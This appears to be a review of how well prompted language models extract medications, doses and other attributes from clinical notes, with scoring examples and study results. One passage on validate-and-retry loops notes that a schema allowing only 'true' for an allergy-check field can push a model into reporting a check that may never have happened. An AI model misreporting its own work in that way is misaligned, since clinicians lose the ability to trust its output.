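# How reliably large language models extract clinical information when labelled data are scarce

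## Clinical notes, scarce labels and how extraction is scored

Clinical information extraction means turning the free text of medical records into structured entries, such as a table of a patient's medications and doses. Hospitals already store some facts, such as laboratory values and billing codes, in structured fields. But doctors still write much of what matters in prose, including why they stopped a drug, how the patient reacted to it and what they might try next. Researchers want those facts in tables so that they can find patients to study. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* that people still pick most study groups by hand, which keeps the groups small.

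Large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text, offer a shortcut. Someone writes an instruction in ordinary English, pastes in the note and gets back a list. Agrawal and colleagues got useful results this way from GPT-3, an OpenAI model not trained specifically for medicine. It is harder to check whether the list is right, because that requires notes an expert has already labelled, and few of those are available.

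### A note and its table

Here is a short invented note of the kind a clinic might produce:

> 68 yo F, f/u. Started doxycycline 100 mg PO BID for 3 weeks for Lyme. Cont metformin 500 mg PO daily for T2DM. Lisinopril d/c'd 2/2 cough. PCN allergy.

A clinician sees a 68-year-old woman at a follow-up visit. She takes doxycycline by mouth (PO) twice a day (BID) for Lyme disease and metformin for type 2 diabetes. She no longer takes lisinopril, because it made her cough, and she is allergic to penicillin. The correct table, in the note's own wording, is this:

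| Medication | Status | Dose | Route | Frequency | Duration | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doxycycline | active | 100 mg | PO | BID | for 3 weeks | Lyme |
| metformin | active | 500 mg | PO | daily | – | T2DM |
| lisinopril | discontinued | – | – | – | – | – |
| PCN | neither | – | – | – | – | – |

The last five columns hold medication attributes, the facts attached to a drug. Medication status is whether the patient takes the drug, has stopped it, or neither, as when the note mentions it only as an allergy or a proposal. The columns and their permitted values make up the schema, which determines what counts as correct. For example, "reason" here means the reason for taking a drug, so the cough does not belong in the lisinopril row. A schema without the "neither" status would leave out penicillin.

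The example shows most of what makes clinical notes difficult for software. "2/2" is shorthand for "secondary to" but looks like a date. The last sentence leaves out who is allergic. Real notes have typing errors as well as incomplete sentences, and *Challenges and practical approaches with word sense disambiguation* lists both among the obstacles to processing clinical text.

Even a good dictionary could not resolve all clinical abbreviations. Moon and colleagues (2014), in *A sense inventory for clinical abbreviations and acronyms created using clinical notes*, found 949 meanings for 440 common abbreviations, with some meanings specific to one kind of practice. The best of three reference works covered 11% of those meanings. The rest must be inferred from context, and the same abbreviation can have two meanings in one sentence. Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022), in *Deciphering clinical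 abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, give the example of a "pt with chronic lbp who failed pt", meaning a patient with chronic low back pain whom physical therapy did not help. They also counted 180 medical abbreviations that are also English words, such as "us" for ultrasound.

Doctors' local habits also affect which abbreviations appear in notes. In *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters*, Toomath and Hibbert (2025) found 1,668 uses of 350 different abbreviations in 200 letters from one hospital in Western Sydney. Almost half of the abbreviations appeared only once. Nearly four fifths appeared in five letters or fewer, and Toomath and Hibbert suspect that individual doctors made these up. People also struggle to interpret abbreviations. In an earlier Sydney study that Toomath and Hibbert cite, up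 to 47% of general practitioners misread common ones in hospital letters.

### What labels are for, and why they are scarce

A label is a correct answer attached to a piece of text. The table above is a set of labels for the invented note. Developers need labels both to train a system and to test it, and large language models have changed training much more than testing.

Fine-tuning, the older method, adjusts an existing model's parameters using labelled examples of the task. One of the fine-tuned systems that Agrawal and colleagues used for comparison was trained on 10 fully annotated notes containing 154 medication mentions. Another was trained on 4,800 labelled abstracts of clinical trials. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets instructions and the text, with no worked examples and no training on the task. Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples to the prompt (one-shot prompting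 adds one) without changing the model's parameters.

Measuring how often a prompted model is wrong still requires a reference standard, meaning answers set by human experts. Even people writing zero-shot prompts usually use a few labels to check whether the wording works. Agrawal and colleagues kept five examples per task for that purpose.

Privacy is the first reason reference standards are rare. Before a hospital can share notes, it must remove everything that could identify a patient. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the cost and complexity of that step as often the major barrier to creating clinical text datasets.

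Expert time is the second. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction*, Goel, Gueta and colleagues at Google Research (2023) timed seven raters as they marked drug names, doses, routes, frequencies and durations in hospital discharge summaries. The raters' training ranged from medical assistant to attending physician. A first pass took 17.6 minutes per document on average, and an expert's corrections took another 9.1. At that rate, a thousand summaries would take about 445 hours. When a language model produced the first draft, human time fell to 11.3 minutes per document, but an expert still had to correct every one.

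### The shared corpora and their rules

Most work in the field has relied on a handful of datasets. The i2b2 datasets came from a research centre at Partners HealthCare in Boston, which released de-identified notes for each public competition it ran in reading them. The competitions have been called n2c2 since 2018, and Harvard Medical School's *n2c2 NLP* gives their history. MIMIC is a set of hospital databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Boston. Moon and colleagues built CASI, the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory, from dictated notes at hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota. The sizes below come from n2c2's *Data Sets*, from Johnson and colleagues for MIMIC, and from Rajkomar and colleagues for CASI.

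| Corpus | Text | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2009 | 1,243 discharge summaries | medications and attributes, in 268 of them | signed agreement |
| i2b2 2011 | 978 clinical files | which phrases refer to the same thing | signed agreement |
| n2c2 2018 (medication track) | 505 discharge summaries, taken from MIMIC-III | medications and adverse drug events | signed agreement |
| MIMIC-IV-Note | 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports | none for medications | training course, approval and signed agreement |
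| CASI | 37,502 snippets | the meaning of one abbreviation in each | public |

MIMIC-IV-Note, which covers only one hospital, has more than a thousand times as many discharge summaries as the 2009 competition has labelled ones.

The signed agreements kept these notes away from commercial models. Under Partners HealthCare's *Data Use and Confidentiality Agreement*, academics who receive i2b2 data may not share it with "any other person or entity, including any subcontractor" without written consent. Sending a note to a company's model through its API, the interface by which one program calls another over the internet, is sharing in that sense. PhysioNet (2026), the repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that distributes MIMIC, also forbids users in its licence to share access to the data with anyone else. So in 2022 researchers could not lawfully run GPT-3, which they could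 reach only through OpenAI's API, on the labelled corpora.

PhysioNet's guidance has changed since then. *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) kept the ban on ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API but suggested alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude. The current rules, in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorse no platform and strongly recommend running a model locally. Researchers who still use a cloud service must verify that the company does not keep the data, train on it or let employees look at it. If they cannot verify this, they should not use the service. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026), which runs to November, contains no newer rule on language models.

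The 2025 notice is a little awkward because PhysioNet restates a flat ban on sending the data through APIs and then sets conditions for doing so. A cautious researcher would run the model locally. The bigger practical change since 2022 is that hospitals and universities can now run capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines without sending the notes elsewhere.

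Getting the data has become harder for some users. PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Russia and four other countries from certain datasets under a US Justice Department rule (*2025 News*, 2025), and in June 2026 it warned other applicants of significant delays.

### New labels on public text

Newly labelled MIMIC notes would still have been subject to the agreements. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), anything derived from MIMIC counts as sensitive and should be shared only under the same terms as the original. Agrawal and colleagues used CASI instead because its snippets were already public, and they wrote new labels for tasks CASI was not designed for.

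Two authors, both with a background in medicine and clinical language processing, labelled the data for three tasks. For each task, they first labelled some examples together to settle the rules. Each then labelled the same 105 snippets independently, and the two reviewed their answers together and agreed on a final version. The first set links pronouns to the phrases they stand for, the second has 340 medications with their status, and the third has 313 medications with 533 attributes. Five snippets in each set were for writing prompts, and the other 100 were for testing.

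The annotators selected the snippets deliberately, so they are not a representative sample of clinical text. For the status task they wanted notes in which treatment changes, but only about 5% of a sample of CASI snippets qualified. They therefore searched for terms such as "discont", "switch" and "side effect", found 1,445 candidates, removed pure medication lists and drew 105 at random. For the attribute task they reduced the number of medication lists, which had been much easier for earlier systems than narrative text. Scores on these sets therefore reflect performance on hard passages more than on typical notes.

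Some labelling rules affect how to read the scores. A drug temporarily on hold counts as discontinued. The status set labels allergies and proposed drugs "neither", whereas the attribute set follows the 2009 i2b2 guidelines and ignores allergies. The penicillin row in the invented example would therefore be correct in the status set but an error in the attribute set.

Public text also has a drawback, because a model may have been trained on the snippets. The new labels did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3, but Agrawal and colleagues then published them online, so later models may have been trained on the labels too. The original CASI labels are also noisy. Rajkomar and colleagues found 118 cases where "pr" was labelled "pr interval" although the snippet already read "pr interval", so expanding the abbreviation as labelled would produce "pr interval interval".

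### Scoring an output

Suppose a model returns this table for the invented note:

| Medication | Status | Dose | Route | Frequency | Duration | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doxycycline | active | 100 mg | PO | BID | 3 weeks | Lyme |
| metformin | active | 500 mg | PO | BID | – | T2DM |
| lisinopril | active | – | – | – | – | cough |

Metformin has the wrong frequency. Lisinopril appears as a current drug taken for a cough, and the penicillin allergy is missing.

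To score the table, treat every filled cell as one entry. A true positive (TP) is an entry that matches the reference standard, a false positive (FP) is an entry in the output that does not, and a false negative (FN) is a reference entry that the output lacks. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

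Precision is the share of extracted entries that are correct, and recall is the share of true entries that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

The output has 16 filled cells and the correct table has 17. If we count "3 weeks" as a match for "for 3 weeks", 13 cells match. That leaves 3 false positives (metformin's "BID", lisinopril's "active" and "cough") and 4 false negatives ("daily", "discontinued" and the two penicillin cells). Precision is 13/16, or 0.81. Recall is 13/17, or 0.76, and F1 is 26/33, or 0.79. A wrong value counts against the system twice, as a false positive for the value it gave and a false negative for the correct value it missed.

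Under exact matching, "3 weeks" is also wrong because it omits "for". Now 12 cells match, and precision drops to 0.75, recall to 0.71 and F1 to 0.73. The missing word lowers F1 by six points, as much as listing lisinopril as a drug the patient still takes. Agrawal and colleagues report the same mismatch in a GPT-3 output and call it trivial.

Scoring word by word gives partial credit. "3 weeks" then matches two of the three words, for an F1 of 0.8 on that cell instead of zero. The choice of scoring method can change the gap between two systems. On dosing frequency in the CASI attribute set, a fine-tuned comparison system scored 0.76 by the word and 0.41 by the phrase, while GPT-3 scored 0.91 and 0.87.

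Word-level scores can mislead too. GPT-3 correctly named both treatments compared in one trial abstract, inhaled fluticasone and placebo, but got an F1 of 0.70, partly because the annotators had not marked the word "inhaled". Some evaluators relax the matching by hand. Rajkomar and colleagues, for example, accepted "right atrial" for "right atrium" in 138 cases where the grammar called for it.

Scoring also has to check which drug each value belongs to. If a system gave metformin the 100 mg and doxycycline the 500 mg, every dose in the note would be in the output, but the table would be dangerous. Goel and colleagues therefore report two scores, one for the fields alone and one that also requires each field to be linked to the right drug. On a first pass over i2b2 summaries, their medically trained raters reached an F1 of 0.84 on the first and 0.78 on the second, so a perfect 1.0 may be an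 unrealistic standard for a model. Experts often disagree about durations and reasons. Agrawal and colleagues cite estimates of 0.2 to 0.5 for the F1 between annotators on these fields, and Goel and colleagues dropped the reason field from their study because human labels varied so much.

All of these are item-level figures, computed over single entries. Case-level accuracy, the share of notes in which every entry is right, is a much stricter measure. A system that got each cell right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 17 cells of the invented note right in only about 42% of attempts.

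## How a prompted model turns a note into a table

A language model produces text, but a hospital database stores rows and fields, so other software has to prepare the note for the model and convert the answer afterwards. For the invented note, a full system would take six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Split | the note | sections or sentences |
| Write the prompt | the text, the task and the schema | instructions and text in one message |
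| Generate | the prompt | the model's answer |
| Constrain (during generation) | the schema and the model's next-word probabilities | an answer in valid JSON |
| Resolve | the answer | entries in the table |
| Validate and retry | the entries | accepted entries, or a list of errors for another attempt |

JSON is a standard text format for named fields that other programs can read. Many systems skip a step or two.

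### Splitting the note and writing the prompt

The invented note is short enough to send whole. Hospital discharge summaries can run to several pages, and models miss a lot in long text. In *LLM-IE*, Hsu and Roberts (2024) ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B on the 2018 n2c2 medication notes, with eight worked examples in the prompt. With the whole summary in one prompt, the model found 35% of the labelled entries. When it worked sentence by sentence, it found 62%, and precision rose from 0.74 to 0.85, but computing time per note rose from 44 to 114 seconds.

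Splitting can also remove context that the model needs. If a note has the heading "Allergies" with "PCN, sulfa" on the next line, separating the two lines makes the "PCN, sulfa" fragment look like a list of current drugs. Sentences such as "This had been working previously", from one of the CASI snippets, mean little without the sentence before them.

Next comes the instruction. For the invented note it might read:

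> List every medication in the note. For each one, give its status (active, discontinued or neither) and, where the note states them, the dose, route, frequency, duration and reason for taking it. Copy the note's own words. Leave out anything the note does not state.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can produce errors. Agrawal and colleagues first tried separate prompts for active medications "if any" and discontinued medications "if any". When a note had two active drugs and no discontinued ones, GPT-3 usually answered the second prompt by listing active drugs. A single prompt that asked for all the drugs with their statuses avoided the problem, because there was always something correct to list.

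The position of the instructions also matters. Many models accept a system message for standing instructions and a user message for the text. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the same instructions from the system message to the user message, and the share of unreadable first answers from one Llama model rose from 1.7% to 7.9%.

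### Generating the answer

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers often set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. The first record for the invented note should look like this:

```json
{"medication": "doxycycline", "status": "active", "dose": "100 mg",
 "route": "PO", "frequency": "BID", "duration": "for 3 weeks",
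 "reason": "Lyme"}
```

That is a lot of text for one drug, and developers cap the length of the answer. If the model reaches the cap, the list stops early, and in this note the penicillin allergy would be the first entry lost. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 433 sentences from Japanese case reports. With a cap of 900 tokens, about a fifth of the sentences hit the limit, and these held about half of all the entries. The larger models found 57–59% of the entries in them, against 91–94% in the other sentences. Some of that gap may exist because sentences with many entries are harder. Still, raising the cap on the same models lifted F1 by 0.05 to 0.09. These models were fine-tuned, but a prompted model that writes out a list faces the same limit.

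### Forcing valid JSON

Constrained generation prevents the model from writing anything that breaks the schema. As Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, describes it, software first compiles the schema into a set of rules about what may come next. At each step it then blocks every token that would make the output invalid. If $s$ is the text so far, $p(t\mid s)$ the model's probability for the next token $t$, and $A(s)$ the set of tokens the schema still allows, the model samples from

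$$p'(t\mid s)=\frac{p(t\mid s)}{\sum_{u\in A(s)}p(u\mid s)}\quad\text{for } t\in A(s),\qquad p'(t\mid s)=0\ \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose the model is filling in the status of lisinopril and gives "stopped" a probability of 0.6, "active" 0.3 and "discontinued" 0.1. The schema does not allow "stopped", so the software removes it, which raises "active" to 0.75 and "discontinued" to 0.25. The model will then probably record lisinopril as a current drug, even though it originally gave a total probability of 0.7 to the two values with the correct meaning. The prompt should therefore list the permitted values as well as the schema, because this makes the model more likely to favour "discontinued" from the start.

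The schema guarantees that the answer has the right fields, types and permitted values, but not that any of those values are correct. The faulty table from the scoring example would satisfy the schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

Chavan tested five small general-purpose models on 14 non-medical tasks. Constraining the output to a schema raised the share of valid output to 100% for every model, from as low as 79%. The content often improved too, because some errors had been errors of form, such as a price written as text instead of a number. Constraints did not prevent mistakes that the schema allowed. For example, one task required two actions, and the smallest model produced only one.

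Constraining the output gave almost no gain in accuracy on clinical text. Han and colleagues tested nine models on sorting phrases into 109 categories without examples, and the best reached an F1 of only 0.34, even with partial matches counted. For seven of the nine, constraining the output changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. The other two models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the constraint covered the whole output, including the reasoning, the F1 of one of these models fell from 0.15 to zero. It recovered to 0.17 when Han and colleagues constrained only the final answer.

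Yang and colleagues had three models rewrite 70 real admission notes without changing any facts. With the schema enforced, all 630 outputs were valid JSON. But in the median note, the rewritten text kept only 33% to 70% of the original numbers, depending on the model. The measure is rough because it counts "three" in place of "3" as a loss, and rewriting is a different task from extraction. Even so, valid JSON does not guarantee that the output kept the doses.

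Constraints can also make extraction worse when the schema is long and complicated. Commercial model providers support only part of the JSON Schema standard, and *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% in its structured mode. The drop may be smaller for a medication table, which is much simpler than a credit agreement.

### Guided prompts and resolvers

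Agrawal and colleagues could send text to GPT-3 and read its output, but they could not block tokens because they had no access to token probabilities. They had to convert the free text into entries afterwards, using code they called a resolver. If $x$ is the note, $a$ any extra information (such as which pronoun to explain), $p$ the prompt template and $f$ the model, the resolver is a function $R(x,a,f(p(x,a)))$ whose output fits the schema. For the note "switched Advil for Tylenol", GPT-3 might output "Tylenol and Advil", which the resolver has to turn into a list of two drugs.

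How much code it takes to turn a model's answers into a table depends on how predictable their format is. Agrawal and colleagues therefore introduced guided prompts, which include one worked example in the desired format to steer the model towards that format.

Their pronoun task shows how a guided prompt can reduce the code needed to interpret a reply. One snippet describes a patient's drugs for multiple sclerosis and continues, "This had been working previously". Asked without guidance what "This" refers to, GPT-3 replied that the sentence was unclear but "seems to be referring to the Rebif regimen". The resolver had to find the useful words in that reply and match them to words in the note, which took 50 lines of code. The guided prompt gave one solved example and started the answer with the words "This" refers to and an opening quotation mark. GPT-3 completed it with "her current regimen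 for her MS", and the resolver needed only one line of code, to strip the closing punctuation.

When the prompt contained no example, the model listed medications and their statuses in several layouts. Some answers put each drug on its own line and others separated the drugs with commas. The status came after a colon or in brackets, and a few answers grouped the drugs under "Active" and "Discontinued". The resolver needed 32 lines of code to handle these layouts, remove doses and drop words that did not occur in the note. With one example in the prompt, it needed 8 lines to split the answer at the bullet points and read the status from the brackets.

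The example seems to help mainly by showing the model the format. On the pronoun task, precision rose from 0.58 without an example to 0.77 with a correct one, and to 0.78 with one whose answer was deliberately wrong.

Resolvers also make errors. The 32-line version deletes words absent from the note, which removes some that the model invented. But the same rule would delete a correct entry if the model expanded "PCN" to "penicillin". In the attribute task, the resolver assigns everything on a line to the drug on that line, so it cannot repair a dose that the model attached to the wrong drug.

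Constrained generation has replaced most of this code, though some conversion remains. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, extracted nursing observations with numeric codes. Some codes had a leading zero in the reference standard ("03") but not in their system's output ("3"). This mismatch caused 147 of their 485 false negatives and 159 of their 608 false positives, even where the clinical content was right.

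*Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) recommends that this clean-up change only formatting. Turning "Schizophrenia" into "schizophrenia" is fine, but shortening "Simple Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia" changes the diagnosis. The guide also recommends flagging answers the software cannot read. Hsu and Roberts' package instead discards malformed items from the list, each of which may become an omission.

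### Validating and trying again

A validator checks the finished entries against fixed rules. If it finds an error, the system sends the answer back to the model with a list of the problems and asks for a correction. Shen (2026) tested this in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* with three open-weight models on 320 written scenarios, allowing up to three repairs. The share of outputs that met the schema rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. Most failures involved notation, such as "BD", the abbreviation for twice daily in many countries, where the schema required "BID".

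Shen did not check whether the answers were clinically right, and the validator can accept wrong ones. In the invented note, metformin is taken daily, but the frequencies permitted in Shen's schema include QD (once a day) and BID (twice a day), not "daily". The validator would reject "daily" until the model rewrote it as "QD", but it would accept "BID", which is wrong. The schema also has two fields that record whether the system has checked for allergies and drug interactions, and only "true" is valid. A model that answers "false" has to try again, which can lead it to report a check that may never have happened.

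When Yang and colleagues relied on the prompt alone, one model's output was still unusable after a retry for about a fifth of the notes. Asking a model to review its own content can help a little. Karim and Uzuner added a second pass in which the model compared its entries with the source text, and F1 rose from 80.27% to 80.36%. Checking whether the note supports each entry requires different tools from checking the output's form.

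### Six ways to word a prompt

*An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) compared prompt styles on the five tasks that Agrawal and colleagues had used. It tested GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini and Meta's LLaMA-2. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

A prefix prompt is a plain instruction, and a cloze prompt leaves a blank to fill in. An anticipatory prompt tries to anticipate the next question, a heuristic prompt supplies hand-written rules, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks for intermediate reasoning. The ensemble takes a majority vote among the other five. Separately, they tried adding two worked examples. The accuracies on the medication tasks were:

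| Prompt | Status, GPT-3.5 | Status, Gemini | Status, LLaMA-2 | Attributes, GPT-3.5 | Attributes, Gemini | Attributes, LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Cloze | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Anticipatory | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Heuristic | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Chain of thought | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
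| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Two examples | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The best prompt depended on both the task and the model. For GPT-3.5, the plain instruction scored highest on status, though a spread of four points on 105 snippets is probably too small to rank the prompts. On attributes, prompts with rules or reasoning scored eight points higher than the plain instruction. Scores varied most on the pronoun task, where the cloze prompt was GPT-3.5's worst, at 0.60, and Gemini's best, at 0.81.

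Sivarajkumar and colleagues write that examples consistently helped on three of the five tasks, including status, but in their own results LLaMA-2 had its lowest status score, 0.42, when the prompt included examples. They report only accuracy, which does not separate missed drugs from invented ones.

### What systems look like in 2026

The review *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (2026) describes a workflow that combines prompts, output schemas and retrieval. In retrieval, software searches a collection for material relevant to the note and adds it to the prompt. The material can be guideline excerpts, standard medical vocabularies or a hospital's own word lists, none of which require labelled notes. A hospital's word list could supply the meaning of "2/2" in the invented note.

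Other systems retrieve labelled examples. Karim and Uzuner worked with synthetic nursing transcripts and a schema of 193 kinds of observation. For each new transcript, their best system retrieved the 30 most similar of 122 labelled transcripts and put them in the prompt with their correct answers. With the full schema, this raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.72 for the open-weight Llama 4 Scout and from 0.77 to 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

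Karim and Uzuner also tried shortening the schema to the observations that looked relevant. Without retrieved examples, this raised Llama's F1 to 0.69. With GPT-5.2, recall rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but precision fell from 0.82 to 0.70. They suspect that the model treated the short list as a checklist and filled in items on weak evidence. GPT-3 had a similar bias when Agrawal and colleagues asked it for discontinued drugs.

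Many of these systems now run inside the hospital. *Who labels best?* (2026) compared 18 open-weight models on CT reports, using a single workstation. The prompt defined each field and listed the permitted answers. Yang and colleagues used a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, which limited them to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Keeping notes on cheap local machines can therefore mean using a weaker model.

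### When "zero-shot" includes labelled notes

A system is truly zero-shot if its developers wrote the prompt and chose the settings without seeing any correct answers for the task. Many studies use the term more loosely, to mean only that the final prompt contains no examples.

Saha and Edgcomb call their workflow zero-shot, but they revised the prompts against 100 labelled synthetic notes per task. They added rules for denials and past symptoms after early errors with both. They also used the labels to choose the cut-off between yes and no for answers on a rating scale. They then tested the frozen prompts on 200 other notes, which is sound practice, but it measures performance after tuning on 100 labels. Sivarajkumar and colleagues likewise refined their prompts against annotated samples until the results were satisfactory or stopped improving. Agrawal and colleagues used five snippets per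 task, which is much closer to having no labels.

The distinction matters most to a hospital with no labels, because it cannot tell which of its candidate prompts works best. LLaMA-2 scored 0.64 on medication status with the best of the six prompt types and 0.48 with the worst. A paper can report the 0.64, but a hospital choosing a prompt without labels could have ended up with either score.

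## Extracting medication names, doses and other attributes

To extract medication information, a system has to find each drug, find details such as its dose, and match each detail to the right drug. Older systems often used separate programs for these steps. A prompted model does them all in a single answer, but it can still make a mistake at any step. Accuracy also varies so much between attributes that a hospital can learn very little from a single score for "medication extraction".

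### How one missed word spreads

The invented note begins its treatment list with "Started doxycycline 100 mg PO BID for 3 weeks for Lyme". If a model misses the word "doxycycline", perhaps because of a typing error, the drug's status and five attributes have no row to go in, so the table loses 7 of its 17 cells. Even if everything else is correct, recall falls to 0.59 and F1 to 0.74.

The result is worse if the model assigns the details left without a drug to another drug. It might attach "100 mg", "BID" and "for 3 weeks" to metformin, the next drug in the note. The table would then show metformin 100 mg twice a day for three weeks, when the note has 500 mg daily and no end date. F1 drops to 0.57. All three wrong values appear in the note, so software that only searched the note for them would not detect the errors.

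Linking can also fail even when the model has found every drug and attribute. In "metformin 500 mg and glipizide 5 mg, both BID", the frequency applies to both drugs, but a rule that links each attribute to the nearest drug would leave metformin without a frequency.

Modest error rates compound over the three steps. If a system finds 90% of the drugs, finds the dose for 90% of those, and links 95% of these doses correctly, only 77% of doses end up in the right row (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95). Anyone who works from a ready-made table, such as *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a large dataset drawn from MIMIC discharge summaries, also inherits its extraction errors.

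Errors accumulated in the fine-tuned system that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GPT-3. One program marked the drugs and attributes, and a second linked each attribute to its drug. The second could link a dose correctly only if the first had marked the longest word in the drug's name. The system's F1 for doses was 0.78 for marking the phrase and 0.67 when the dose also had to be linked to its drug.

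### The 2022 baseline

Agrawal and colleagues measured drug finding and attribute extraction on separate sets of snippets, using the medication status set for drug finding. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 reached a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.83, so it missed about one drug in eight, and about one in six of its entries was wrong. Some of the wrong entries were not drugs, including one that was a procedure. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised precision to 0.92 but recall only to 0.90. ScispaCy, a free text-processing library used as the rule-based comparison, had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.67. It often failed on brand names and on abbreviations with several meanings.

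These scores are slightly inflated because the annotators merged repeated mentions of a drug into one entry, so a model that missed two out of three mentions could still get full credit. In the attribute set, every mention counted separately, and GPT-3's F1 for drug names was 0.75, even with an example in the prompt.

The attribute results, given here as F1 scores, are all one-shot:

| Attribute | Word by word | Whole phrase | Linked to the right drug |
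|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Route | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Frequency | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Reason | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Duration | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last two columns come from different prompts, each with its own worked example, so the difference between them can't be attributed to linking alone. The score for reason rose from 0.21 to 0.34. Still, the scores for route and frequency fell by a large amount, and the human raters in Goel and colleagues' study also scored lower once linking counted.

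Sivarajkumar and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies of up to 0.96 for GPT-3.5 on the same snippets, far higher than the linked F1 scores above, but the two measure different things. Their sample prompt for this task is "What is the recommended dosage of [drug] for [condition] and how often?" A prompt like this supplies the drug, so the model does not have to find it. It also asks for the recommended dose, which a model could answer from general medical knowledge without reading the note.

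### Why people disagree about reasons and durations

Doses are short and look alike, while reasons and durations are longer and often have unclear boundaries. In Agrawal and colleagues' example of the attribute task, a patient took "325 mg of aspirin per day for three years for a TIA" (a brief, stroke-like episode), and the duration is given as "three years", without the "for". In another snippet, the label included "for", so GPT-3's answer, which left it out, did not match. A model with one example has little chance of guessing the right convention when the people who wrote the rules were inconsistent themselves.

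Durations and reasons are also hard to define. A duration can describe past use, as in three years of aspirin, or give an instruction, as in three weeks of doxycycline, and a researcher might want only one of these. Reasons are harder, because annotators can reasonably disagree about what to mark. Suppose a doctor writes, "BP still 160/95. Increased amlodipine to 10 mg." One annotator might mark "BP still 160/95" as the reason and another only "160/95". A third might leave the field empty, because the doctor never states that the blood pressure was the reason for the increase.

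Partial credit for single words raises the score for duration from 0.25 to 0.52, so unclear boundaries probably explain much of the low score. The score for reason is only 0.38 even with partial credit, which suggests that GPT-3 and the annotators often chose different words altogether.

If two experts agree at an F1 of 0.5, a model that copied one of them perfectly would still score only 0.5 against the other. Annotators agreed at only 0.2 to 0.5 on these fields, so the model's 0.34 for reason is within the human range and its 0.16 for duration is below it. The low scores therefore count less heavily against the model, though its output is no more usable.

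### Short prescriptions in mixed languages

Finding attributes is easier when each line of text holds a single prescription. *Zero- and Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition and Text Expansion in Medication Prescriptions* (Isaradech, Riedel and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 100 such lines from 19 discharge summaries at a hospital in Chiang Mai, Thailand. The lines mix English, Thai and Latin abbreviations with local brand names. For instance, "Thyrosit (50) 0.5x1 o ac" means half a 50-microgram tablet of levothyroxine, once a day, by mouth, before meals. One physician labelled the lines and another checked them. The team used 25 lines to write prompts, 25 to choose among the prompts and 50 for the final test.

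One study compared six prompts: two with no examples, two with five and two with ten. On the field for instructions, both zero-shot prompts had an F1 of zero, while both ten-example prompts scored 1.00 with partial matches counted. The examples probably helped by showing what to put in the field rather than by teaching the model pharmacology. The zero-shot prompts named the column but did not explain that it should repeat the whole end of the line, such as "1x1 po ac". Adding a sentence to explain this might have produced much of the same improvement without any labels.

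On the 50 test lines, the best ten-example prompt had these F1 scores:

| Field | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Strength (the number) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Unit | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Route | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instructions | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The average score was 0.79 for exact matches and 0.92 for partial matches. The 0.94 in the abstract is the score on the 25 lines used to choose the prompt. Exact matching counts small slips as errors, such as "Simvas(40)" instead of "Simvas", so the partial score is fairer for drug names.

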